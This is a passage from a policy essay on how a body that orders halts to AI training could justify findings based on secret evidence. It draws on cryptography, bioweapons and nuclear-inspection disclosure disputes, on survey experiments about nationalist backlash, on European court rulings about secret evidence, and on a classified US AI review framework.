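Three competitors apparently stopped valuable research for weeks in response to a request whose reasons were not public, which is encouraging for a body that would call for training halts. But Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses themselves, so they did not need to be convinced that the weaknesses existed. They also gave up only one line of research, rather than the training of their next product. In a training halt, most developers would have found nothing alarming in their own work and would have to trust a finding about someone else's.

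Even so, Wheatley reported that, according to a Reuters source, Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated, and some feared that Chinese laboratories would catch up. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for such research and to demand a first look at significant results. Cybersecurity experts doubt that this would work, because foreign employees could lose access to research they had written themselves, and laboratories abroad could continue the work.

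### The results that outsiders could check

The lattice papers got a much clearer reception. On 16 November, Anthropic gave them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. Two weeks later, on the day the papers came out, CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far beyond reach. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards. A day after publication, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the papers did not break lattice-based cryptography.

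Even after publishing, Anthropic faced what Matishak and Martin described as a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away. But these critics knew what they were arguing about, and organisations had specific advice to follow within a day, whereas with the secret discoveries, people were still arguing about which algorithm was affected.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies. Anthropic could publish the lattice papers because they gave attackers no practical help, whereas the secret discoveries might. Scientists will usually find the least serious warnings easiest to check, because the evidence for them is safer to publish. But the panel read the papers for two weeks before publication without any apparent leak, so outside experts could in principle have assessed the secret findings in the same way.

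### Bird flu papers and a change of mind

Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in the United States. Fouchier had described his team's virus at a conference as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

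Most flu scientists could not read the papers and had to argue about them from press reports. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mainly flu experts, who had access to the papers. The group favoured full publication after a delay, partly because health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and nobody had a workable system for sending the missing details only to those officials.

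The US board met again at the end of March. It read revised papers, questioned both researchers and received a classified briefing on the risk of misuse. By then Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, although many people had believed they did. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

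The board's defenders could say that it followed the evidence, but one member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result, with too many speakers who had an interest in publication. Outsiders could not fully judge his complaint because part of the briefing was secret. A halting body that reversed a finding after a closed briefing would face the same difficulty, because its critics could not tell whether new facts or political pressure had caused the reversal.

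Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the two papers, but that does not prove the first recommendation wrong, since even a small chance of a pandemic can justify caution. The case does show that secrecy can make a danger look larger than it is. Many people pictured an airborne virus that killed most of those it infected, and only further disclosure corrected that impression.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists were more open about their evidence when they warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Alongside the article, the scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages that set out the biology, the uncertainties and why they thought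 countermeasures would probably fail.

The scientists who warned about mirror life had little to gain from the alarm. Several had worked towards mirror life or related technology, and the lead author, Kate Adamala, gave up a project to build a mirror cell. Scientists who condemn their own research have a low *f* in the earlier arithmetic. Because they published their reasoning, critics could respond in detail. Some chemists doubted that anyone could make a mirror cell soon, and feared that restrictions would also cover harmless work on mirror-image drugs. The scientists who gave the warning thought such a cell was at least ten years away.

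The warning about mirror bacteria led to international meetings and calls for a moratorium, even though nobody had made or tested one. Scientists can therefore take a danger seriously without experimental proof if they can follow the argument for it. But this openness was possible because the case relied mostly on known biology and the technology did not yet exist. A trigger finding would concern an existing system that might be worth stealing. When treaty drafters set the decision criteria, they could follow the mirror-life example more closely by publishing a full argument for why a given capability would be dangerous, and doing so before any model has it.

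### Confirming a claim without publishing it

Sceptics are right that a claim of danger is not itself evidence of danger. But an honest halting body would also withhold hazardous evidence, so some sceptics are wrong to treat withholding as a sign that no evidence exists.

Evidence may also need to stay secret for a long time. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly wait about 90 days before publishing it so the maker can fix it. Replacing encryption takes years, and US government deadlines for important systems fall around 2030. A recipe for a pathogen may never become safe to publish. Scientists who believe danger claims only after seeing all the evidence would therefore ignore some real dangers until it was too late.

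An independent tester can help by repeating the test in private and publishing the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It published the success rate but not the attack itself. It also reported that the model had failed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, and that the networks had no active defenders. Scientists have more reason to trust a tester that reports such limits.

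In the invented example, the scientist put the chance of danger at 25 per cent after the developer's alarm. If an independent tester would confirm a real danger 90 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time, its confirmation would raise that chance to about 86 per cent. The confirmation would add almost nothing if the tester had only repeated what the developer told it instead of examining the model itself. This is why it matters how Whitehouse's centre knew that the cryptographic discovery was valid.

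Biology tests can work the same way. In December 2025 the institute reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task as those using only the internet. It did not publish the plans. A randomised trial by the research group Active Site then put 153 novices in a real laboratory, and those with AI were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than those without it. Both results may be right, since writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Scientists could discuss why the results differed, even though neither group had published anything that would help an attacker.

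Mathematical proof can provide a stricter check on claims whose evidence is withheld. In March 2026, researchers at Google reported that a future quantum computer could attack a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than earlier estimates suggested. They withheld the crucial details and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. This works when the claim is a precise statement that a computer can check. A computer can't check in this way whether a model gives decisive help to amateurs, because that depends on how people behave in a laboratory. A halting body would still need human testers for such claims.

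Those testers would not convince everyone. The British institute relies on companies for access to unreleased models, and its government has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A Chinese scientist could reasonably suspect it of favouring American firms, or of being too quick to find danger in a Chinese model.

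## When do outside restrictions on secret grounds provoke nationalist backlash?

Most citizens of an accused country would never read a tester's report. They would learn about a trigger finding from their own politicians and news media, who might describe it as a foreign attack. Backlash is a rise in support for the restricted conduct, or for the government engaged in it, caused by the outside pressure. Suppose that 50 in 100 citizens want their country's leading AI company to keep training its model. If a foreign order leaves that number at 50, it has persuaded nobody. If the number rises to 57, the order has made it politically harder for the government to comply. (The figures are invented.)

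### Why pressure might backfire

People get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, including their nation. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, argues that citizens who think a rival is attacking their country's standing will defend it by looking for counterarguments, and may end up happier with their government's conduct than before. Secrecy could make the insult worse if the halting body shows its evidence to only some countries' scientists.

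Leaders also gain from defiance. In the University of Chicago's *When does shaming work*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the public rewards leaders who stand up to foreign pressure and turns against those who give in. *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Keen 2025), a review of Terman's book, repeats one Ugandan journalist's view that President Museveni signed a harsh law against homosexuality in 2014 precisely because President Obama had threatened him in public. When the evidence is secret, a leader can also claim that none exists, and opposition politicians and reporters who have not seen it can hardly contradict the claim.

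People may also distrust the accuser. In *Backlash*, Terman (2016) expects defiance when the accuser has weak ties to the accused country, seems biased or inaccurate, or condemns the country instead of its behaviour. Secrecy makes such distrust matter more, because people cannot judge the evidence for themselves.

### Experiments on foreign criticism

In February 2016, Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users. Some read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, some read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. American criticism reduced complaints about women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. Criticism from the African Union had no effect. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride.

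The effect disappeared after respondents read another sentence, in which the American spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people. They were answering the question for the second time, so some may have just calmed down by then. Still, a body that orders a halt would probably do better to name a model and a test result than to accuse a country of recklessness.

Real events can have similar effects. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* compares Chinese opinion before and after President Obama's 2011 meeting with the Dalai Lama, and finds that the meeting made people more likely to believe China was democratic.

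The reaction may depend on who hears the criticism. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three news stories they wanted to read. About a third chose one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, and they tended to be less nationalist than the rest. Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned each person to read either that story or one about monster films.

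The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among everyone else, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points. This backlash did not change what they thought of the government's handling of the virus. People had lived through the epidemic and already made up their minds about it. Few people have a settled opinion about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, so a trigger finding could move their views more, in either direction.

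Reading the criticism also made the reluctant readers 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry into the outbreak, including one by the United Nations. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that offended citizens may have wanted an inquiry to prove their government right. If so, citizens angry about a secret finding might still welcome an outside review of it.

These results suggest that foreign criticism does little harm if only interested people hear it, and that a government that wants a backlash has to spread the news. A body that orders a halt to AI training could not expect the order to go unnoticed, since it would be widely reported.

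Americans react in much the same way. In an experiment Terman describes in the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, one group read about a human rights organisation criticising other countries' criminal justice systems, and largely approved. Another group, who read the same text with the United States as the target, were less willing to support or donate to the organisation and rated America's human rights record more highly. A halt aimed at an American company could therefore provoke a patriotic reaction at home, even if Americans had supported halts in principle.

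*Whose critique matters?* (Abramson, Menon and Gitlin, 2024) reports a survey, which UC Merced dates to autumn 2021, that showed Jewish Israelis criticism of their country's human rights record from an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American. Support for improving human rights fell only when the critic was not Israeli. This gives a body that halts AI training a reason to look for scientists in the accused country who would endorse its finding.

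Other studies found no backlash, or the opposite. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz surveyed national samples of Americans about the Paris climate agreement and found that foreign criticism made them more willing to comply with it. Matias Spektor studied Brazilian reactions to foreign criticism over the climate and concluded that critics need not fear driving countries out of climate agreements.

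Whether a restriction provokes backlash may depend on its subject. Gruffydd-Jones expects backlash mainly on topics that governments have already made a matter of national pride, as China and Israel have done with human rights. American and Chinese politicians routinely describe AI as a race between their countries, so in this respect AI looks more like human rights than air pollution.

### When an accusation makes people less suspicious

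Distrust can produce backlash even without wounded pride. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, September 2025) reports an experiment with 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others that the International Criminal Court had. The American accusation slightly lowered average belief in Russia's guilt and support for sanctions. The court's accusation had little average effect, but it was significantly more persuasive than the American one.

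The arithmetic used earlier for scientists explains how this can happen. An accusation raises suspicion only if people think the accuser is more likely to make it when it is true (*t*) than when it is false (*f*). If they think the opposite, it lowers suspicion. For example, if someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of guilt, and puts *t* at 0.4 and *f* at 0.6 (invented figures), the accusation lowers that chance to 40 per cent. Someone could reasonably hold such a view of a rival government. A Chinese citizen who thinks Washington targets Chinese companies for being successful rather than dangerous would take an American accusation as a sign that the company was doing well.

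People also trusted the United States less as a source after it made an accusation, but trusted the court more after it did so. Chaudoin and Lim conclude that governments would persuade more people by speaking through international organisations. That favours a halting body over a national government, provided the public does not see the body as an arm of that government.

The court is a useful comparison because it kept the contents of its 2023 arrest warrants secret to protect victims and witnesses. But the respondents did not read about the secrecy, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have mattered. They also lived in countries that nobody was accusing. Such countries would matter in a halt because developers might move their training there.

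### Sanctions on Israel and Russia

On 11 November 2015, the European Commission called on EU countries to enforce the labelling of goods from Israeli settlements in occupied territory (INSS, *The EU Decision to Indicate the Origin of Products from the Settlements*). The economic stakes were small, since settlement products made up 1.5 per cent of Israel's exports to the EU in 2013, according to Quartz. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018) found in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* that the decision nonetheless increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. Terman notes that the Israeli ambassador in Washington responded by filling that year's holiday gift boxes with products from the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

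Grossman and colleagues also ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Israelis were likely to favour concessions only if a key ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, which the researchers thought very unlikely. The EU's grounds were public, since the locations of the settlements were well known, so openness alone does not prevent backlash.

Russians reacted differently to Western sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Timothy Frye, in *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019), used experiments in two surveys and found that telling Russians about the sanctions did not make them rally behind their government, and made some groups support it less. The sanctions did worsen Russians' opinion of the countries that imposed them, but people reacted more strongly to the annexation, which was the reason for the sanctions, than to the sanctions themselves.

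Frye's last result gives reason to doubt that disclosure will calm a hostile public. Most Russians approved of the annexation, so reminding them that it was the grounds for sanctions gave them no reason to oppose their government. Citizens who are proud of a national AI company might similarly take published evidence of its model's alarming abilities as proof that their country is winning.

### The documents that Iran could not keep

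The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, has spent two decades trying to use secret evidence against Iran, which rejects it. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents appeared to describe work on converting uranium, testing detonators and fitting a nuclear warhead into a missile. Iran called the allegations baseless but agreed in 2007 to look at the documents and give its assessment.

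The agency began showing Iran much of the material in early 2008. In its report that May, the agency listed 18 documents it had presented, but explained that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. The governments that supplied the material had set that condition. This was an unusual level of disclosure, since the accused could see some of the evidence but could not take it home for its own experts to examine.

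Iran replied at length that the documents were forgeries. Its officials argued that anyone could have altered electronic files and that real secret papers would have carried security markings. They conceded that some details were accurate, including that Iran had tested fast-acting detonators, but said the tests were for conventional and civilian uses. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, urged the governments concerned to let Iran have copies, and in 2009 the agency reported that those governments' restrictions were making detailed discussion with Iran harder.

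The agency had good reason to check the documents carefully, because in March 2003 it had exposed as forgeries letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It compared the Iranian laptop material with information from more than ten countries, its own inspections, and what it had learned from members of a nuclear smuggling network. When it heard that a foreign explosives expert had helped Iran, it confirmed by three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in the country. In November 2011 it published a long annex that judged the information "overall, credible", because the technical details, names and dates from different sources were consistent.

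Iran dismissed the annex as politically motivated, and Robert Kelley, an American engineer and former IAEA inspector, also thought parts of it weak. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons-related effort before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some technical skills. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. If that conclusion is right, Iran's denial was false, even though its complaint about access was fair.

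More disclosure did not change Iran's answer. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had stolen a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and it later showed some of them to journalists and gave material to the IAEA. Iranian officials called that archive fake too. A government that knows an accusation is true does not need to see the evidence, so releasing more mainly helps persuade others. The inspectors' work persuaded the IAEA's board enough that it kept pressing Iran.

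It is much less clear whether the secrecy hardened Iranian public opinion. *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (2010), by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, found that nuclear energy had become a sacred value for a minority of Iranians, and that offering them economic benefits for giving it up increased their opposition to a deal. But the experiments tested reactions to a proposed bargain and did not mention the documents.

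In one human rights case, who made the accusation did seem to matter. Terman compares Western and Brazilian pressure on Iran in 2010 over Sakineh Ashtiani, whom a court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. Terman argues that European condemnation made it harder for Iran's leaders to back down, and that pressure from Brazil, then on friendly terms with Iran, was much more effective. The sentence was not carried out. One case is not enough to show that Brazil was the reason, but a body that halts AI training might still want a country friendly to the accused state to deliver its finding.

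### How China answers American claims

Chinese officials usually respond to foreign security claims by attacking the motives behind them. In early 2025 Australia's government, the US Navy and NASA, among others, barred staff from using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on official devices. An Australian minister cited unpublished advice from the security agencies. In February Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China never required companies to collect data illegally, and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology.

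In December 2025 the US communications regulator blocked approval of new foreign-made drones, citing a security finding by other parts of the government. The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, had been asking for a security audit for months and complained that nobody had released the information behind the finding. China's foreign ministry again accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

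In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote the government had information that Chinese organisations were copying American AI models on an industrial scale by using large numbers of proxy accounts to collect the models' answers. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies.

In the drone dispute, DJI asked for evidence, while the Chinese government complained about discrimination. Publishing the evidence might have satisfied DJI, or at least given it something to answer. It would have done less to satisfy Beijing, which could still complain about a true finding if the United States ignored similar risks from other countries. A halt on AI training would raise the same doubt about neutrality.

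Public denials may also hide what officials believe. American agencies have accused a Chinese group, which they call Volt Typhoon, of breaking into US ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. Chinese agencies published reports in 2024 dismissing this as an American invention. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission. A halting body should therefore not assume that a government disbelieves a finding just because it calls the finding fabricated.

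China also makes accusations without publishing its evidence. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, but published no technical proof. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. An account linked to China's state broadcaster then told readers that the chip was unsafe. If an international body relied on Chinese evidence about American technology, many Americans would probably react as Chinese officials do now.

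State media can decide how much the public hears about foreign pressure. Gruffydd-Jones found 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, between 1979 and 2011. The newspaper mostly reported pressure from the United States, especially when relations were tense. If the government wanted to comply with a halt, it could limit coverage, so a loud campaign against a finding would partly reflect an earlier decision not to comply.

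Chinese shoppers have sometimes seemed to rally as well. After the United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, Huawei's share of China's smartphone market rose to about 42 per cent that autumn, from about 25 per cent a year earlier, according to the research firm Canalys. Patriotism was probably one reason, but Huawei was also losing customers abroad, which gave it a strong incentive to sell harder at home.

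### Has anyone isolated the effect of secrecy?

None of these studies separates the effect of secrecy from the effect of foreign pressure. The experiments on foreign pressure varied whether people read about the pressure, who it came from, or how severe it was, but not whether the accuser had shown its evidence. Myrick's experiments did vary secrecy, but they asked Americans about their own government. Iran and China are examples of how governments react to an accusation based on evidence they have not fully seen, but nobody can observe how they would have reacted if the evidence had been published.

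An experiment could separate the two by giving respondents in one country the same story about a halt on training their country's leading AI model. Half would read that their own regulator had ordered it, and half that an international body had. Within each half, some would read that the evidence was public and see a summary of the test results, and others that it was secret. A further group would read about the model but no halt. Everyone would then say whether the company should continue training. With invented figures, the percentages in favour might look like this:

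| Who orders the halt | Evidence published | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own regulator | 38 | 44 |
| An international body | 45 | 57 |

If 50 per cent of people who read about no halt wanted training to continue, the international order would cause backlash only when its evidence was secret. Secrecy raises support for continued training by 6 points when the national regulator orders the halt and by 12 when the international body does. The 6-point difference is the extra harm that secrecy does because the order comes from abroad.

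Such a difference is hard to measure because chance affects all four groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group, or more than 12,000 in each country. That is nearly twice the size of Chaudoin and Lim's whole sample. A second version could add a statement by the respondents' own government that no evidence exists, since such a denial would probably follow a real order.

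The countries that matter most are the United States and China, and the experiment would be harder to run in China. Gruffydd-Jones asked about women's rights partly because Chinese rules prohibit surveys on more sensitive human rights topics. Researchers could probably ask about a fictional company and an unnamed international body, but people might react less strongly than they would to an order against a company they knew.

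## How far can published reasons and criteria replace the evidence?

A government that wants to defy a halt can tell its citizens that no evidence exists, and this will sound most convincing if the halting body has published only a conclusion. The body can usually publish more without helping anyone build a weapon. It can publish its decision criteria long before any finding. When it orders a halt, it can publish its reasons and explain why it is withholding the rest.

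Decision criteria limit the body's discretion. If they require a trial with at least 100 volunteers, the body cannot order a halt based only on one inspector's alarming session with a model. The criteria also let outsiders roughly check whether the body treats developers alike.

A statement of reasons issued on the first day commits the body to one account of the danger and makes that account harder to change later. US officials gave three explanations for the June order against Anthropic, and the company had to guess which one mattered.

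The explanation for withholding evidence is meant to answer the suspicion of a cover-up. It should describe what kind of material is missing, how much of it there is and what harm publication would do. Myrick's experiment on secret negotiations suggests that a good reason makes secrecy more acceptable, but outsiders can rarely check the reason. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia and killed nine men, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued. The Air Force withheld the accident report, saying it would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without reading the report. When one engineer's daughter obtained a declassified copy in 2000, she found an account of poor maintenance and almost nothing about the equipment. A later court refused to call the Air Force's claim a fraud, but the case is a standard example of why people distrust such explanations.

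### Criteria that leave something out

When the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, it had already published its criteria for doing so. The criteria depended on how far a virus had spread between regions of the world and did not include how many people it killed. The new swine flu virus met them. After governments had spent heavily on vaccines, the disease turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused the organisation of serving drug companies.

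Two decisions by the organisation made the accusation more plausible. It kept the names of its emergency committee members confidential to protect them from pressure, and weeks before the declaration its staff removed a website description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. An outside review in 2011 found no sign of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy about names and the inconsistent descriptions of pandemics.

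The organisation had followed its criteria and still lost trust, because the criteria did not measure what people cared about. A halting body could lose trust in the same way if its criteria measured a model's biology exam scores and the public wanted to know whether an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help. It would do best to debate what the criteria should measure while drafting them, before anyone knows whose model will fail.

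### Do people weigh reasons or just notice them?

Some psychologists suspect that almost any reason will persuade people to comply with a request. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported an experiment at a university copying machine in New York. A researcher approached people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. The favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages than the other person and large if the researcher had more. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

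| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 24 |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93 | 24 |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94 | 42 |

Having to make copies is no reason to go first, since everyone in the queue had to. Langer and colleagues called such reasons "placebic". The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but didn't help with a large one. Each group had only 15 to 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment in 1985 with better and worse reasons and found that their quality mattered even for small favours. People were less willing to help someone who just did not want to wait.

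A halt would require a large sacrifice from developers, so an empty statement of reasons would probably not persuade them. It might persuade members of the public who lose nothing by agreeing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on how computer systems should explain themselves, draws a similar lesson from Langer, that people notice when an explanation is missing but may accept an empty one unless something prompts them to think about it. Opponents of a halt would challenge the stated reasons within hours, which would prompt the public to think about them.

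The most encouraging evidence for a halting body comes from a Swedish study by Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and two colleagues. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014) gave people stories about decisions in schools. In some, the decision makers met in the open. In others, they met behind closed doors and afterwards either justified the decision carefully or did not. Careful justification made people more willing to accept the procedure, and openness did better than justification only when people saw an almost ideal discussion. If this holds for halts, a body that cannot open its files could recover much of the lost acceptance by carefully justifying its decisions. But few readers can judge a reason about virology from their own experience, as they can a reason about a school. Also, nobody in the stories suspected the decision makers of inventing their reasons.

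*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) comes closer to the case of an expert system. It tested how people reacted to an algorithm that refused a visa or flagged someone for welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving outsiders access to the algorithm did, though the effects differed between the two situations. Access alone is of little use to people who cannot read code, just as few citizens could understand a volunteer's conversation about growing viruses.

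In *To Justify or Excuse?* (2003), John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt pooled 54 samples, mostly from workplaces, and found that explanations made people think a decision fairer and retaliate less, particularly when the outcome was bad. Excuses, in which the authority says it had no choice, worked better than justifications, in which it says it did the right thing. Binding criteria would let a halting body offer such an excuse, because it could truthfully tell a developer that the treaty left it no discretion.

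However, people can welcome an explanation without acting on it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts liked and looked at explanations of an AI system's recommendations, but did not accept significantly more of the recommendations. The researchers thought the explanations had reassured users without being examined, much like Langer's empty reasons. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a software agent less after a full explanation of its choices than after none. They trusted it more after a contrastive explanation, which covers only why the agent did one thing instead of another. The researchers suspect that the full explanation was too long or complicated. For a halt, the useful contrastive explanation is probably one of why this model failed when last year's model passed.

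These users were deciding whether to rely on a helpful tool, and none was losing a training run. The Swedish and workplace studies provide better evidence about acceptance, but neither involved an authority whose honesty was in dispute.

### How thin is too thin?

European judges have had to decide how much an accused person must be told when the evidence is secret. After the September 11 attacks, Britain detained foreign men without trial because it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. Eleven of them took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, the court allowed Britain to keep evidence secret as long as each man knew enough about the allegations to answer them, a minimum that lawyers call the "gist".

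The court applied the test to each man separately. Some had been told of specific allegations, such as buying particular equipment or meeting named suspects on stated dates. A man could rebut such allegations by proving he had been somewhere else, so the hearing was fair even though much of the evidence remained secret. Others had been told little more than that they were accused of belonging to an extremist group. In two cases, Britain had disclosed evidence that the man raised money but withheld the evidence linking it to terrorism. The court found for four of the men because the case against them rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on material they could not see.

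The EU's top court set a similar rule in *ZZ* in 2013. Britain had refused entry to a French and Algerian national who had lived there for 15 years, and a tribunal had upheld the refusal, giving its reasons only in a secret judgment. The EU court held that a state may withhold evidence if it can prove that disclosure would harm its security, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds for its decision.

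Judges have been less demanding when less was at stake. In *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven against an official who had lost his security clearance without learning why, partly because Czech judges had seen the whole file. In 2020 it ruled for two Pakistani students whom Romania had expelled as security threats. The students had received no specific allegations, yet Romania's intelligence service had publicly described what they had supposedly done in a press release the day after the first Romanian court ruling in their case.

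A halting body would not answer to either court, but European judges could review the laws that enforced its orders, as they did for Kadi. Judges might require less disclosure for a company's training run than for a person's liberty. A halting body would still do well to apply the test in *A and Others* and check whether the developer could answer each reason if it were wrong.

If the evidence is hazardous, the body can pass that test fairly easily, because success rates and trial dates contain no biology. The test is much harder to pass if the evidence comes from an informant, because the details an accused government would need to answer the claim might identify the source. Britain met this problem after *A and Others*, when its highest court applied the ruling to control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. Ministers revoked some of the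 orders rather than disclose more. A halting body with the same duty would sometimes have to choose between losing a source and dropping a halt.

### The American framework that nobody may read

The United States is a current example of a government that keeps its criteria secret as well as its evidence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days with such a model before its release and help choose "trusted partners" who get it early.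 IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order did not specify which factors would set the threshold or how much of this the public would learn.

Officials finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the text, the legal basis and the names of the participants. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Trump's order classifies only the hacking tests and not the framework. It cites an unnamed official who told Axios in August that officials need not "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. It also cites reports that the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either phrase. If those reports are right, publication would reveal little to an enemy, but it would show developers that the government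 had kept most of its discretion.

In September the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus printed the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and remarked that conspiracy theorists might start to wonder what the government was hiding. On 30 October another office withheld all 30 records it had found, but explained its decision for each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the resulting Vaughn index, the American legal term for a list that gives each document's date, length and subject and the legal ground for withholding it. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model early, and the government wants to protect the confidential customer lists from which it drew the names.

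Such an index is a useful model for a halting body, because readers can accept one ground and dispute another. Protecting customer lists is a plausible reason to withhold names, but it does not justify withholding the seven-page framework itself. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, although the official in August had suggested that it was unclassified. An apparent conflict like this can do more harm than giving no explanation. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it, but the index as Bot Mutiny describes it does not settle the question.

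*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. They asked for the rules of the review, not the classified test questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares the review with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to selected companies but not to most smaller and open-source developers. The Center for American Progress, which leans towards the Democrats, warned that a president could secretly give one party early access to a model before an election.

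Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he tells the court that he does not oppose careful review of powerful models, but that a business can plan only around rules it can see, "however strict they may be". He has had to consider moving engineers from new products to backup systems in case the government switches off another model. He also says that outsiders cannot distinguish even-handed security decisions from arbitrary ones when the criteria are secret. Rothrock has an obvious interest in open rules, but the planning problem he describes would arise under an honest regulator as much as under a corrupt one.

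None of this measures how many people think less of the framework because it is secret, and the critics are organised groups with causes to promote. The framework is also national and nominally voluntary. Still, the dispute suggests that secret criteria provoke opposition that secret evidence alone would not, since people who would never ask to see the hacking tests are asking to see the rules.

### Gaming, leaks and boilerplate

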